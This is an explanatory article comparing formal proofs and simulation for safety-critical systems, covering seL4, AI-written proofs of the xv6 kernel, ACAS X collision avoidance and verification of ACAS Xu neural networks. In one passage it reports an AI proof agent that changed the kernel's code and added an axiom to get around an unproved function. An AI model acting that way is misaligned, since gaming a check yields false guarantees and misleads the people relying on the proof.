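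The attackers, professional penetration testers known as the Red Team, had broken into the original helicopter within an hour. For the new version, they received the design documents, analysis results, source code and compiled programs. When their first attacks failed, DARPA gave them access to the partition of the mission computer that ran the camera. They could not get out of that partition or disrupt anything beyond it, on the ground or in flight with two test pilots at the controls. Cofer and colleagues also report flights in which an infected USB device failed to disable the camera and tampered camera software failed to change the helicopter's route. In 2021 DARPA invited hackers at the DEF CON convention to attack the quadcopter, and Gernot Heiser (2021), one of seL4's creators, reported that they also failed.

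DARPA describes the Red Team as "mathematically guaranteed to remain stuck in that partition". The guarantee covers the kernel's isolation of the partition, under the assumptions above, but much of the aircraft's software was not formally verified. The flight computer ran VxWorks, an unverified commercial operating system, because the hardware required it. The engineers accepted this because the verified mission computer stood between it and the outside world. They also had not verified the camera software or most of the tool that assembled the final system.

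The requirements also included little about flying well. The team assumed that an authorised user may give any command, even one that destroys the helicopter, and that nobody can stop an attacker from jamming the radio. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) points out that the project's guarantee about incoming messages covered only malformed ones, so a harmful command in the correct format could still get through.

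### Why this software was provable

The seL4 group had all the source code, written in a language whose meaning they could define mathematically. They could also state precisely what each operation should do, in a specification about a third as long as the C code.

The seL4 developers designed the kernel with the proof in mind. It ran on one processor and checked for interrupts only at a few chosen points, which avoided most of the interleavings that had caused trouble in the Remote Agent. The developers also avoided several C features that were hard to reason about. *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026) notes that complex functions such as memory management lie outside the kernel and therefore outside the proof.

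Finally, the theorem is about a computer and the programs on it. Proving it requires a model of the processor, whose behavior is documented in a manual, but no model of wind, roads or people. A driverless car doesn't meet this last condition, because its safety depends on roads and people, and it usually lacks a precise specification too.

### Proofs written by AI

Until recently, the labour of writing proofs was reason enough not to attempt them, but that changed quickly in 2026. In February, *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) reported an AI system that proved 341 of 660 theorems from the seL4 project (52 per cent), with up to 256 attempts at each. An earlier system had proved 27 per cent of a different sample.

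*Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, Kan and Ertel, July 2026) describes an experiment in which Claude Code, a general coding agent, tried to prove one lemma at a time. A proof checker returned the error from each failed attempt, and the agent could try up to thirty times. It proved all 4,257 lemmas in the core of Iris, a framework for reasoning about concurrent programs, and all 217 in a set about Rust's standard libraries. Earlier systems had proved between 12 and 48 per cent of the theorems in easier collections. Nobody has to trust the AI, because the checker rejects any faulty proof. But experts had already decided what the lemmas should state, so the experiment did not test whether an AI system can decide what to prove.

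In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) describe verifying xv6, a small Unix-like teaching kernel that was not built for verification. It runs on several processors at once and includes a file system. The work took the two MIT researchers and their AI agents 102 days and cost less than $3,000 in subscriptions, plus computer rental.

| | seL4, 2009 | xv6, 2026 |
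|---|---|---|
| Code | 8,700 lines of C, 600 of assembly | 6,657 lines of C and assembly |
| Proof, with libraries and generated files | 200,000 lines | 1.6 million lines |
| Human work | About 20 person-years, including tools | Two researchers over 102 days |
| Processors | One | Several |
| Designed for proof | Yes | No |

The theorems are not equivalent, because the one for xv6 does not yet show that programs keep making progress or that one program cannot learn another's data. Even so, the agents save a great deal of labour, including on maintenance. When the researchers updated the kernel's source code, the agents typically repaired the proofs in about 35 minutes, although most of those repairs were mechanical.

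The researchers still had plenty to do, including typing about 160,000 words of instructions. They found the agents good at completing proofs but poor at choosing the concepts to build them from. One agent could not prove a function correct because of a bug it had not spotted, so it changed the kernel's code and added an axiom to get around the problem. At another point, the project's theorem about surviving power cuts was worthless because it assumed that the disk returned to its original contents at every restart. A proof checker cannot catch this kind of mistake, since the proof is valid. An agent had noted the flaw in a long design document that the researchers had not read in full.

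### What cheaper proofs do not supply

If proofs keep getting easier to produce, they may well replace a good deal of testing for a driverless car's ordinary software. Engineers would also need a requirement for how the car should drive and a model of traffic before they could prove the whole car correct and stop simulating.

Engineers have to specify which collisions a car must avoid and what it may assume about other people. They can't simply require that it never hit anyone, because a pedestrian may step out closer than the car's stopping distance, and only a car that stays parked could guarantee meeting that requirement. An AI system could suggest more specific rules, but a proof would show only that the car follows them. Klein and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their seL4 proof, which does not guarantee that the specification describes what users expect.

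The xv6 project gives some idea of how hard it is to model even a computer. Kaashoek and Zeldovich started from an official formal description of the processor and added their own models of memory and devices. They then ran 77 small tests on an emulator, ran the applicable ones on a real circuit board and a simulated processor as well, and found 35 discrepancies between the results and the model. Many were harmless, but their disk model handled requests strictly in order, while the emulated disk could reorder them, so they had to correct the model and revise the proof. The proof therefore depended on testing, and there is no official description of drivers or pedestrians to start from.

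### A proved monitor around an unproved planner

Advocates of formal methods reasonably reply that nobody needs to verify the whole vehicle. Luckcuck (2021), in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, recommends explicit, checkable rules for high-level decisions. Designers would confine learned components to tasks such as recognising objects, and prevent failures in those components from spreading. One way to contain failures is to use a monitor, a small program that checks each command before the vehicle carries it out.

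Suppose an unproved planner controls a car's speed, and a stationary obstacle lies at distance $d$. At speed $v$, with brakes that slow the car at rate $b$, the car needs a distance of $v^2/2b$ to stop. The monitor checks the situation every $\tau$ seconds and lets the planner accelerate, at a rate of at most $a$, only if

$$d \;\geq\; v\tau + \tfrac{1}{2}a\tau^2 + \frac{(v + a\tau)^2}{2b}.$$

The first two terms are the distance the car may cover before the next check, and the last is its stopping distance from the new speed. If the test fails, the monitor applies the brakes.

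The proof uses the invariant $d \geq v^2/2b$, which means that the car always has room to stop. If this holds at the start, it continues to hold. When the planner accelerates, the test guarantees enough room at the next check. When the monitor brakes, the distance to the obstacle and the stopping distance shrink by the same amount. The car therefore never hits the obstacle, whatever the planner outputs. At 20 metres per second, with $\tau = 0.1$ seconds, $a = 2$ and $b = 6$ metres per second squared, the monitor takes over about 36 metres from the obstacle.

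The proof would be the same even if the planner were a neural network with billions of weights. A kernel like seL4 can prevent the planner from bypassing the monitor, much as seL4 kept the Red Team inside the camera partition.

However, the monitor gets $d$ from a sensor. If the camera misses a pedestrian, the monitor may let the car accelerate towards them. On a slippery road where $b$ is only 3, the car needs 70 metres, and a monitor still set to 6 will brake too late. If designers assumed the worst about everything, the car would brake constantly, which is dangerous with a lorry close behind. They cannot learn from proof alone how often the assumptions fail or what happens in traffic when the monitor intervenes, so they also need simulation and road trials. Luckcuck also considers the operating environment arguably the biggest external challenge.

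Collins Aerospace (2025) has combined formal verification and simulation for drones. Its engineers ran the company's existing autonomy software unmodified in a virtual machine on seL4, which isolates the software and controls all its inputs and outputs. They used a hardware-in-the-loop simulation, in which real computers operate in a simulated world, to test whether the integrated system could carry out a surveillance mission with several drones.

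## ACAS X: one aircraft system proved in part and simulated as a whole

ACAS X, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X, tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes dangerously close. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began supporting its development at the start of the 2010s, to replace an older system called TCAS. While engineers were still working on ACAS X, researchers proved theorems about its advice and used simulation to search for failures. The proofs and simulations partly covered the same version of the system.

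Proving anything about two aircraft is harder than proving that a car will stop before a stationary obstacle. The other aircraft moves, its pilot may do something unexpected, and the pilot receiving the instruction has to hear it and carry it out. The requirement is easy to state, though. The system should prevent near mid-air collisions, which occur when two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Engineers count these events instead of actual collisions so that they can treat each aircraft as a point and ignore its shape. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, cite an estimate that fewer than one in ten near mid-air collisions would be actual collisions.

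### From rules to a table

TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, is compulsory on large passenger aircraft. It projects the paths of its own aircraft and a nearby one in straight lines. If they are going to pass too close, it calculates whether climbing or descending would give more separation, then picks the mildest instruction that gives enough. Its developers added many if-then rules to this basic logic, for example about when to strengthen or reverse an instruction.

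As air traffic grew, TCAS began to give too many unnecessary alerts, but its rules were hard to adjust. According to Katz and colleagues, any change can have far-reaching effects on the collision risk and the alert rate that are difficult to predict. One reason is that the rules interact through the pilots' responses. If a new threshold delays the first alert by two seconds, the pilot starts climbing later, the aircraft are in different positions when the next rule applies, and TCAS may reverse an instruction it would otherwise have kept. Even small changes therefore needed extensive analysis before approval.

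Accident records could not be used to compare two sets of rules either, because mid-air collisions are too rare. Jet airliners fly about 75 million hours a year and have roughly one mid-air collision per 650 million hours, or one every nine years.

The developers of ACAS X did not write most of its rules by hand. They specified how aircraft and pilots tend to behave and how bad each outcome is, and a computer worked out the best advice. A near mid-air collision carries a large penalty, while issuing, strengthening or reversing an instruction carries a small one. For every state $s$ and every possible instruction $a$, known as an advisory, the computer calculates a score:

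$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\max_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

Here $R$ is the immediate reward, which is negative for a penalty, and $P$ is the probability that state $s'$ comes next. The calculation, called dynamic programming, starts at the moment the aircraft meet, when the outcome is known, and works backwards one step at a time. It produces a table of scores, and in flight ACAS X chooses the advisory with the best average score across the positions where the other aircraft might be.

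The table has two parts. In run 13, the version researchers proved theorems about, the first part has 698,819 points and covers the aircraft's horizontal positions and motion. The second has 38,053,125 points and covers heights, vertical speeds and the advisory already in force. ACAS X interpolates between the points. It also adjusts the scores in flight, for instance to avoid sending an aircraft into the ground or to fit with the advice the other aircraft's system has given.

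An engineer can look up any score, but nobody can review 38 million of them, and a score does not come with a reason. (Researchers have since compressed such tables into neural networks.)

### Safe regions

ACAS X cannot prevent every near mid-air collision, because two aircraft may already be too close for any manoeuvre to help. *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) therefore defines a safe region for each advisory, which is the set of positions of the other aircraft, the intruder, for which the advisory is certain to work.

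Take the advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, and a pilot who reacts at once. The model assumes that the pilot accelerates upwards at a quarter of $g$ or more until the aircraft reaches this rate, which is 25 feet per second, and then climbs at least that fast. The lowest path the pilot may fly is therefore a curve followed by a straight line. Let $h_n(t)$ be its height after $t$ seconds. If a level intruder starts at height $h$ and horizontal distance $r$, and the gap closes at a speed of $r_v$, the advisory is safe when, at every time $t$,

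$$|r - r_v t| > 500 \quad \text{or} \quad h_n(t) - h > 100.$$

The aircraft must be more than 100 feet above the intruder whenever the two are within 500 feet of each other horizontally. If they start head-on at the same height, the aircraft climbs 39 feet in the 3.1 seconds of acceleration and the remaining 61 feet in about 2.4 more seconds. At a closing speed of 800 feet per second, they must start about 5,000 feet apart. If the pilot flies level for five seconds before responding, that distance grows to about 9,000 feet.

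This calculation follows only one path, but a theorem has to cover every path that complies with the advisory. The pilot may climb harder than asked or vary the acceleration, and ACAS X may issue new advisories. Jeannin and colleagues modelled the encounter as a hybrid system, which combines discrete decisions with continuous motion. In each round, ACAS X either keeps its advisory or issues a new one whose safe region contains the intruder. The pilot then chooses any acceleration that complies, and both aircraft fly on for any length of time. Using KeYmaera, a theorem prover for hybrid systems, the group proved that a near mid-air collision never occurs in this model, however many rounds there are.

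A condition that must hold "at every time $t$" is hard to test in a program that has to check billions of cases. The group therefore worked out the borders of each region by hand, as pieces of parabolas and straight lines, and proved in KeYmaera that this description was equivalent to the original. A program could then check an advisory with a little arithmetic, even though the theorem covers infinitely many flight paths.

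### Half a trillion comparisons

The group then compared the safe regions with the table's advice at every combination of grid points, 648,591,384,375 in all. For a pilot who responds after three seconds, 97.7 per cent of the combinations were "safe or unresolvable", meaning that either the table's advisory met the safety condition or no advisory did. The other 2.3 per cent, about 15 billion, were counterexamples, in which the table's advisory failed the condition but another advisory would have met it.

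The 97.7 per cent is therefore not the share where the aircraft are provably safe. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016), a later paper by much the same group, counts the unresolvable points separately in a check limited to about 196 billion combinations. With a three-second delay and comparable assumptions about acceleration, about 15 billion were counterexamples and 11.6 billion were unresolvable, so the advice was provably safe in about 86 per cent of them.

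These percentages count every grid point equally, however rarely aircraft encounter it, and the designers placed points more densely where they expected danger, so none of them is the probability of an accident.

A single counterexample can still reveal a real fault. In one from 2016, the pilot's aircraft is climbing at 33 feet per second. The intruder is 600 feet higher and 4,000 feet ahead, descending at 25 feet per second, and they will pass each other in 20 seconds. If both keep their vertical speeds, the pilot's aircraft will climb 660 feet and the intruder will descend 500, so the pilot will pass 560 feet above the intruder. But the table's advisory is "do not climb". A pilot who obeys at once levels off after gaining about 68 feet, and the intruder then passes about 32 feet above.

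The developers of ACAS X independently found this behaviour through simulation and were correcting it in a later version. Jeannin and colleagues had traced a similar case to poor estimates of horizontal timing in the table, and the developers also set out to improve those estimates.

Many of the other counterexamples were less serious. The theorem assumes that the pilot follows an advisory forever, whereas ACAS X often starts with a mild one and strengthens or reverses it later. When the researchers turned counterexamples into test encounters for the full system, it resolved many of them this way. They then proved a theorem with a weaker condition, which an advisory meets if a later one can still prevent a near mid-air collision. The weaker condition reduced the counterexamples to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on the assumed delays and accelerations. The checks took about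 eight days on ten computers with 48 processor cores each.

The safe regions are proved, but Jeannin and colleagues describe the comparison with the table as a thorough test rather than a verification, because it covers only the grid points. Between grid points, interpolation can select an advisory that is not the best one at any of the surrounding points.

The theorems also assume perfect knowledge of both aircraft's positions and speeds. They assume that the intruder flies in a straight line at constant speed and has no collision avoidance system, and that the pilot's own aircraft does not turn. The comparison leaves out the adjustments that ACAS X makes to its scores in flight. The group defended the straight-line assumption by arguing that most aircraft fly straight most of the time, so ACAS X should handle at least that case.

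### Letting the intruder manoeuvre

In *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) removed part of this restriction by treating the encounter as a game. The pilot and the intruder make independent choices, and the pilot wins if no near mid-air collision ever occurs. The pilot's strategy has to work even if the intruder makes the worst possible moves, though the intruder need not be hostile.

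Suppose the pilot needs a vertical acceleration of at least $a$ relative to the intruder, and the intruder can accelerate up or down at no more than $c$. A pilot who accelerates at $a + c$ achieves this whatever the intruder does. The pilot's aircraft must be able to reach $a + c$, so the theorem excludes intruders that are more agile than the pilot's aircraft. The intruder may change its vertical speed in all three kinds of model the researchers studied, but it may turn only in the simplest kind, where one advisory lasts forever.

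The conclusion is weaker in one respect than the earlier theorem, which showed that every pilot who complied was safe. In the game, a pilot always has some manoeuvre that avoids the intruder, but must choose the right one. The proofs also became much longer. The simplest, with an intruder that cannot manoeuvre, took 163 steps and 18 seconds to check, while the most general took 2,782 steps and 23 minutes.

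Probabilistic model checking deals with uncertainty differently. It computes how likely a failure is from each state of a finite model, given the advice in the table. The probability $p(s)$ is 1 if $s$ is already a near mid-air collision. Otherwise it is an average over the states that may come next:

$$p(s) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s)\,p(s').$$

The checker solves these equations for all states together, so it covers every path through the model. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou used this method on a model derived from an early ACAS X design. Jeannin and colleagues object that this model divides continuous motion into steps, much as the designers did when they computed the table, and so has the same errors. Cleaveland and colleagues also find the model's assumption that the intruder flies a random walk implausible.

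### Why people had to help with the proofs

The researchers could not have given a computer the equations of motion and waited for an answer. Whether a hybrid system can ever reach a bad state is undecidable in general, which means that no program can answer correctly for every system. This limit is stricter than state-space explosion because unlimited time and memory would not remove it.

A single continuous quantity can store a whole number of any size. Let $x = 2^{-n}$ stand for the number $n$. To add one, a second variable $y$ starts at zero and rises at a rate of 1 while $x$ falls at a rate of 2, until $x$ reaches zero. Then $y$ is half the original $x$, so it stands for $n + 1$. Doubling the value in a similar way subtracts one, and the number is zero when $x = 1$. A hybrid system with two such counters can imitate any computer program. A general method for predicting whether hybrid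 systems reach a bad state would therefore determine whether any given program eventually stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do this.

Particular systems may still be provable. For ACAS X, people supplied the safe regions and the main steps of the argument, which left the theorem prover with questions about inequalities between real numbers. These questions are decidable, but the calculations can be extremely slow. Some formulas had as many as 18 variables, so Jeannin and colleagues spent most of their proof effort simplifying the arithmetic.

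### Simulated traffic

Simulation could include the parts of ACAS X that the proofs had left out, but it needed realistic traffic. The developers' main source was nine months of radar recordings from much of the continental United States. They found the times when two aircraft came close and used them to build an encounter model, a program that generates new encounters with similar statistics.

The usual encounter model consists of two Bayesian networks, which represent how the probability of each quantity depends on others. One network generates the starting conditions. It might draw an altitude first and then a speed that is likely at that altitude, since aircraft fly faster higher up. The other network generates changes in motion from one time step to the next, and the simulator applies it repeatedly to produce complete flight paths. If both aircraft are in contact with air traffic control,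 the model generates their paths together, because controllers' instructions make the paths depend on each other.

MIT Lincoln Laboratory used large sets of simulated encounters to compare ACAS X with TCAS. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, reproduce the results:

| Encounter set | Encounters | Near mid-air collisions per 10,000, TCAS | Near mid-air collisions per 10,000, ACAS X | Reduction |
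|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLCEM | 5,956,128 | 2.18 | 1.74 | 20% |
| SAVAL | 75,173,906 | 4.36 | 3.63 | 17% |
| SA01 | 100,000 | 411 | 187 | 54% |

In another set of 293,101 encounters, ACAS X also cut the number of aircraft receiving alerts by 52 per cent.

Chance plays hardly any part in the largest comparison. If each encounter counts equally, it contains about 33,000 near mid-air collisions with TCAS and 27,000 with ACAS X. The choice of traffic matters much more, since the reduction ranges from 17 to 54 per cent between sets. ACAS X was safer in all three, but nobody can say by how much without first deciding which encounters are typical. (For rarer failures, engineers can simulate dangerous encounters more often than they occur and correct for this afterwards, a method called importance sampling.)

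### Searching through random seeds

Developers cannot learn what goes wrong from a failure rate alone. Lee and colleagues, members of the team validating ACAS X, used adaptive stress testing to look for the most likely ways it could fail. The FAA gave them the program as a binary, a compiled file without readable source code. They could feed it sensor readings and receive advisories, but they could not see its memory, so they could not save its state in the middle of an encounter and return to it later to try something else.

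They got around this by controlling the simulator's random numbers. A computer generates such numbers by a fixed procedure from a starting value, the seed, so the same seed always gives the same numbers. The search program chose a new seed for each second of the encounter, which determined how the simulated pilots flew during that second. To return to the situation at the ten-second mark, the program restarted the encounter and replayed the first ten seeds. This required no information about the binary or even about what a particular seed would do.

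The seeds controlled the pilots' ordinary flying. When ACAS X issued an advisory, the pilots always followed it vertically, but their horizontal movements remained random. They responded to the first advisory after five seconds and to later ones usually after three. The sensors made no errors.

The program used reinforcement learning, in which a computer tries actions and favours those that earn a high reward. The reward had three parts:

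$$
\text{reward} =
\begin{cases}
R_E & \text{if the run ends in a near mid-air collision}\\
-d & \text{if it ends without one}\\
\log p(x \mid s) & \text{at every earlier step.}
\end{cases}
$$

Here $d$ is the smallest distance between the aircraft, which steers the program towards a failure. The last line is the logarithm of how likely the pilots' behaviour $x$ was in state $s$. Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying probabilities, so the failing run with the highest total reward is the most likely one. $R_E$ has to be large enough that an unlikely failure scores higher than a likely run without one.

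To find good sequences of seeds, the program built a tree. Each branch was a seed it had tried, and each node was the situation after a particular sequence of seeds. It repeated four steps:

1. Starting from the beginning of the encounter, it followed the branch with the highest value of $Q + c\sqrt{\log N / n}$. $Q$ is the average reward after choosing this seed, $N$ the number of visits to the node and $n$ the number of times the program has tried the seed. The second term is large for neglected seeds, so the program keeps returning to them.
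2. At a node with fewer than $0.5N^{0.85}$ branches, it added a new seed. There are so many possible seeds that, without this limit, it would keep trying new ones and never explore the promising ones further. After 2,000 visits the limit is about 320.
3. When it reached a situation that was not yet in the tree, it added the situation and finished the encounter with random seeds.
4. It added up the rewards, updated the averages along the path and stored the run if it was the best so far.

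### What the searches found

Lee and colleagues first tested run 13, the version in the proofs. They simulated 2,000 encounters from each of 100 starting positions for two aircraft. They found a near mid-air collision from 18 of those positions. In one collision, the aircraft crossed in altitude while a pilot was still reacting to an instruction to climb. The pilot then climbed towards the other aircraft from below. ACAS X reversed its advice, but the pilot could not respond in time.

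Some of the other failures were less realistic. In several, a pilot manoeuvred sharply in the wrong direction before obeying an advisory, or suddenly climbed or dived towards an aircraft that was about to pass. Real pilots receive a traffic alert well before the first advisory, which makes such mistakes rarer, but the simulator did not model the alert's effect. The developers could have made ACAS X react earlier to sudden manoeuvres, but this would have caused more unnecessary alerts.

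The program was trying to cause collisions from starting positions that already made them likely, so the 18 per cent is not a failure rate. The 82 searches that found no failure do not show that their starting positions are safe.

Searches with three aircraft found 25 failures from 100 starting positions. The most important involved the messages that collision avoidance systems exchange in pairs, in which one aircraft tells the other not to climb or not to descend. An aircraft between two others may receive both messages and then fly level while the others pass above and below. In the simulated failure, all three aircraft received conflicting messages. ACAS X gave them all the same vertical rate, so they converged without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew about this problem and were working on it for both TCAS and ACAS X, but finding it confirmed that the search could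 find a real design flaw without access to the code.

To compare ACAS X with TCAS, the researchers ran two simulators on the same seeds and rewarded the search program for causing a failure in one but not the other. They used run 15, a later version of ACAS X, and 2,700 starting positions. The search found 28 near mid-air collisions that happened with ACAS X but not with TCAS, from 10 of the starting positions. It found 39 that happened with TCAS but not with ACAS X, from 22 positions. In some of the 28, ACAS X failed because it alerted later than TCAS, though alerting later also helps it avoid unnecessary alerts. ACAS X therefore does worse than TCAS in some encounters, even though the Monte Carlo results show an overall improvement.

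The group also ran plain Monte Carlo simulation on a laptop for the same computing time as the tree search. Monte Carlo found no near mid-air collisions, while the tree search found more as its time increased. Monte Carlo does find them when it can run millions of encounters, as the comparison with TCAS shows, but only as often as the encounter model produces them. The search is far quicker for a developer who wants examples to study, but it cannot replace Monte Carlo for a regulator who wants to know how often near mid-air collisions occur.

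### Why not learn a model of the binary?

A tester might also try to get a proof about a sealed binary through black-box checking. A program sends inputs to the binary, builds a finite model that reproduces the outputs, and gives the model to a model checker. If the checker finds a failure, the program runs the same inputs on the binary. If the binary behaves differently, the program corrects the model and starts again.

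Testers cannot easily tell when the model is complete. Suppose the binary fails only after one particular sequence of inputs. If there are $k$ possible inputs at each step and the sequence has $\ell$ steps, a tester may have to try all $k^\ell$ sequences to find the failure. Even if ACAS X received only five readings a second, each with ten possible values, there would be $10^5$ possible inputs each second and $10^{20}$ possible sequences of four seconds. At a million sequences per second, trying them all would take about three million years. The simulated encounters lasted up to 50 seconds, and real readings have far more than ten possible values.

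The binary's memory makes it even harder to test. ACAS X estimates the other aircraft's vertical speed from a series of altitude readings rather than receiving it, so a tester cannot look up a given point in the table directly and has to simulate several seconds of flight that lead to it. Jeannin and colleagues could check more than half a trillion combinations because they had the table itself.

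### 279 scripted flights

The developers of ACAS X also flew 279 scripted encounters with real aircraft in two major flight tests. These flights could not measure the risk of a near mid-air collision, because the crews had to keep a safe separation. Even 279 randomly chosen encounters without a failure would have been too few, because they would be consistent, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with a failure rate as high as 1 in 100. The rates in the two largest simulated sets were between 1 and 4 in 10,000.

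The flights were most valuable for their recordings, which the team used to validate and update the simulation tools behind the results from millions of encounters. Katz and colleagues add that the flights exposed several performance problems and let pilots comment on the alerts. Airline pilots later flew with ACAS X in ordinary traffic for nine months, which led to changes in the traffic alerts and in the software that tracks other aircraft. In September 2018 RTCA, an American standards organisation, accepted ACAS X as the successor to TCAS.

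### Ships built from sealed parts

Engineers have since applied adaptive stress testing to other machines, including ships. A modern ship combines an engine, steering, an autopilot and other systems from several suppliers. A supplier can keep its product's workings secret by delivering a sealed simulation model. In co-simulation, a coordinating program connects the models and passes values between them at fixed intervals.

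Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026), in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, extended the method to this arrangement. Their search program chose up to five turning points for each of two ships to steer them towards a third, which had a collision avoidance system. The program had no access to the internal state of the sealed models. Lee and colleagues had handled hidden state by replaying seeds, but this requires a new search for every starting position. Sitorus and colleagues instead trained a neural network with a memory of earlier observations, and could use the same network from many starting positions.

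The trained network caused a collision in 68 of the 100 traffic situations it had trained on. This result does not show how well it would do in new situations. The memory made little difference. Over five training runs, networks with memory averaged 66.8 collisions, while networks without it averaged 65.2 and ranged from 58 to 71.

The researchers then changed the avoidance system so that it turned left instead of right. The number of collisions fell to 19, mostly because the network was unfamiliar with the new behaviour. When they trained the network further on both versions, it caused collisions in 55 per cent of cases with either one. Testers who try an old search on a new version of a system could easily mistake such a drop for an improvement in safety.

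The study tested the search method more than it tested a real product. The simple avoidance system halved the throttle, made a fixed turn and reacted to only one ship at a time, a weakness Sitorus and colleagues knew about in advance. The reward discouraged sharp turns but did not use probabilities learned from real shipping. The 68 collisions therefore lack the link to actual traffic that radar data gave the ACAS X tests.

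### What each method established about ACAS X

The proof group and the developers independently found the same fault in ACAS X's advice not to climb. The proof group found it by comparing the table with a theorem, and the developers found it by running simulated encounters. Their agreement suggests that the simplified model in the proofs was close enough to the real system to expose real mistakes.

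Only proof could rule out failures. If the assumptions hold and the intruder is in the safe region, no compliant flight path leads to a near mid-air collision. The result also remains useful after run 13, because the formulas for the regions do not depend on the table and researchers can compare them with any later version of the table.

The theorems could not have exposed the conflicting messages between three aircraft, because they cover only a single intruder with no collision avoidance system of its own, and the comparison leaves out the adjustments ACAS X makes to coordinate its advice. Lee and colleagues ran the complete binary, so the problem could occur in their simulations without anyone having thought to model it. Simulation was also the only source of a credible failure rate for the whole system, though that rate depends on the encounter model.

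The proofs and the stress tests both assumed that ACAS X received perfect sensor readings and that pilots eventually obeyed it. Neither included a pilot who obeys an air traffic controller instead of the system, as one crew did when the two contradicted each other in 2002. That crew was following the controller rather than TCAS when its aircraft collided with another over Überlingen, Germany.

Jeannin and colleagues discussed with the developers how to build the safe regions into ACAS X. One option was an in-flight check that would replace an advisory outside its safe region with a safe one, much like a proved monitor around an unproved planner. The check would extend the guarantee from the grid points to every advisory that passes it, but only for encounters that match the model. Engineers would still need simulation to find out how often real encounters differ from the model and how the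 changed advice affects the number of alerts.

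## Neural networks that guide aircraft: small ones proved, camera-based ones searched

ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft, advises turns instead of climbs and descents. Its lookup table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for a certified aircraft computer, so researchers explored replacing it with 45 small neural networks that need less than 3 megabytes in total. The networks calculate scores for every position in a continuous range instead of only at the points of a grid, and they could be wrong at any position that nobody has compared with the table.

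Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, note that earlier certification work relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters, which they consider too few to rule out faults in such networks. They tried to prove properties of the networks instead. (Guy Katz led this work. The 2025 survey of collision avoidance systems is by a different Katz.)

Proofs about the small networks took days of computing in 2017, and most now take seconds. Networks that steer by camera have benefited much less, because nobody can describe mathematically which images they will receive.

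### How one unit splits a proof in two

A neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit takes the outputs of the previous layer, multiplies them by fixed weights, adds them up and applies a simple function to the sum $z$. In the ACAS Xu networks this function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

$$\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z).$$

The unit is active and passes $z$ on unchanged if $z$ is positive, and is inactive and outputs 0 if $z$ is negative. Both cases are linear, so once a prover has identified which units are active, the whole network becomes a set of linear equations. Standard algorithms can quickly check whether those equations allow an output that breaks the requirement.

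Usually, though, a unit is active for some of the inputs in question and inactive for others, so the prover has to check both cases. With $n$ such units, there are up to $2^n$ combinations. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 units, which gives up to about $2 \times 10^{90}$ combinations.

A network with two hidden units is small enough to work through by hand. Let the input $x$ lie between $-1$ and $1$, let the units be $a = \max(0, x)$ and $b = \max(0, -x)$, and let the output be $y = a + b$. The requirement is that $y$ never exceeds 1.

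| Unit $a$ | Unit $b$ | Possible inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Inactive | $x \geq 0$ | $y = x$, at most 1 |
| Inactive | Active | $x \leq 0$ | $y = -x$, at most 1 |
| Active | Active | $x = 0$ only | $y = 0$ |
| Inactive | Inactive | $x = 0$ only | $y = 0$ |

The requirement holds in all four cases, which proves it for infinitely many inputs.

A prover can often avoid some of this work. Once it assumes that $x$ is positive, $-x$ must be negative and $b$ inactive, so it doesn't need to split on $b$ as well. If the inputs ran only from 0.2 to 1, both units would be decided from the start. This is why properties that cover a small range of inputs are easier to prove.

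Bounds can make splitting unnecessary altogether. The crudest bound observes that $a$ and $b$ are each at most 1, so $y$ is at most 2, which is true but does not prove the requirement. A better method draws a straight line above each ReLU. Between $-1$ and $1$ this gives

$$a \leq \frac{1 + x}{2}, \qquad b \leq \frac{1 - x}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \quad y = a + b \leq 1.$$

The two $x$ terms cancel, which completes the proof without splitting it into cases. The best current tools carry linear bounds like these through every layer and split into cases only where the bounds are too loose.

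### Reluplex and the ACAS Xu networks

Each of the 45 networks covers one combination of the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Its five inputs are the distance to the intruder, the direction to the intruder, the intruder's heading and the speeds of both aircraft. It has six hidden layers with 300 ReLU units in total, and it scores five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to either side.

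Before 2017, dedicated tools could handle only very small networks, such as those with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints. It starts with values that may violate some ReLU equations and repairs the violations one at a time. It splits the problem into two cases only when it has repaired the same unit five times. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about a tenth of the units was often enough to decide all the others.

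They tested ten requirements, including these:

| Requirement | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | 45 | 41 proved, 4 unfinished | 110 hours |
| With the intruder directly ahead, the advisory is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 for each | All proved | 8 and 3.5 hours |
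| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advisory is "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| With a large vertical separation, the advisory is never a strong turn | 1 | Unfinished | |
| With a large vertical separation and a previous "weak left", the advisory is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Counterexample | 11 hours |

In the counterexample, the network disagreed with the lookup table. Simulations had already shown this discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network. Another requirement was that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advisory when the intruder is distant and slow. It failed on 35 of 36 networks, but this time the requirement was wrong. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, which the researchers decided was acceptable.

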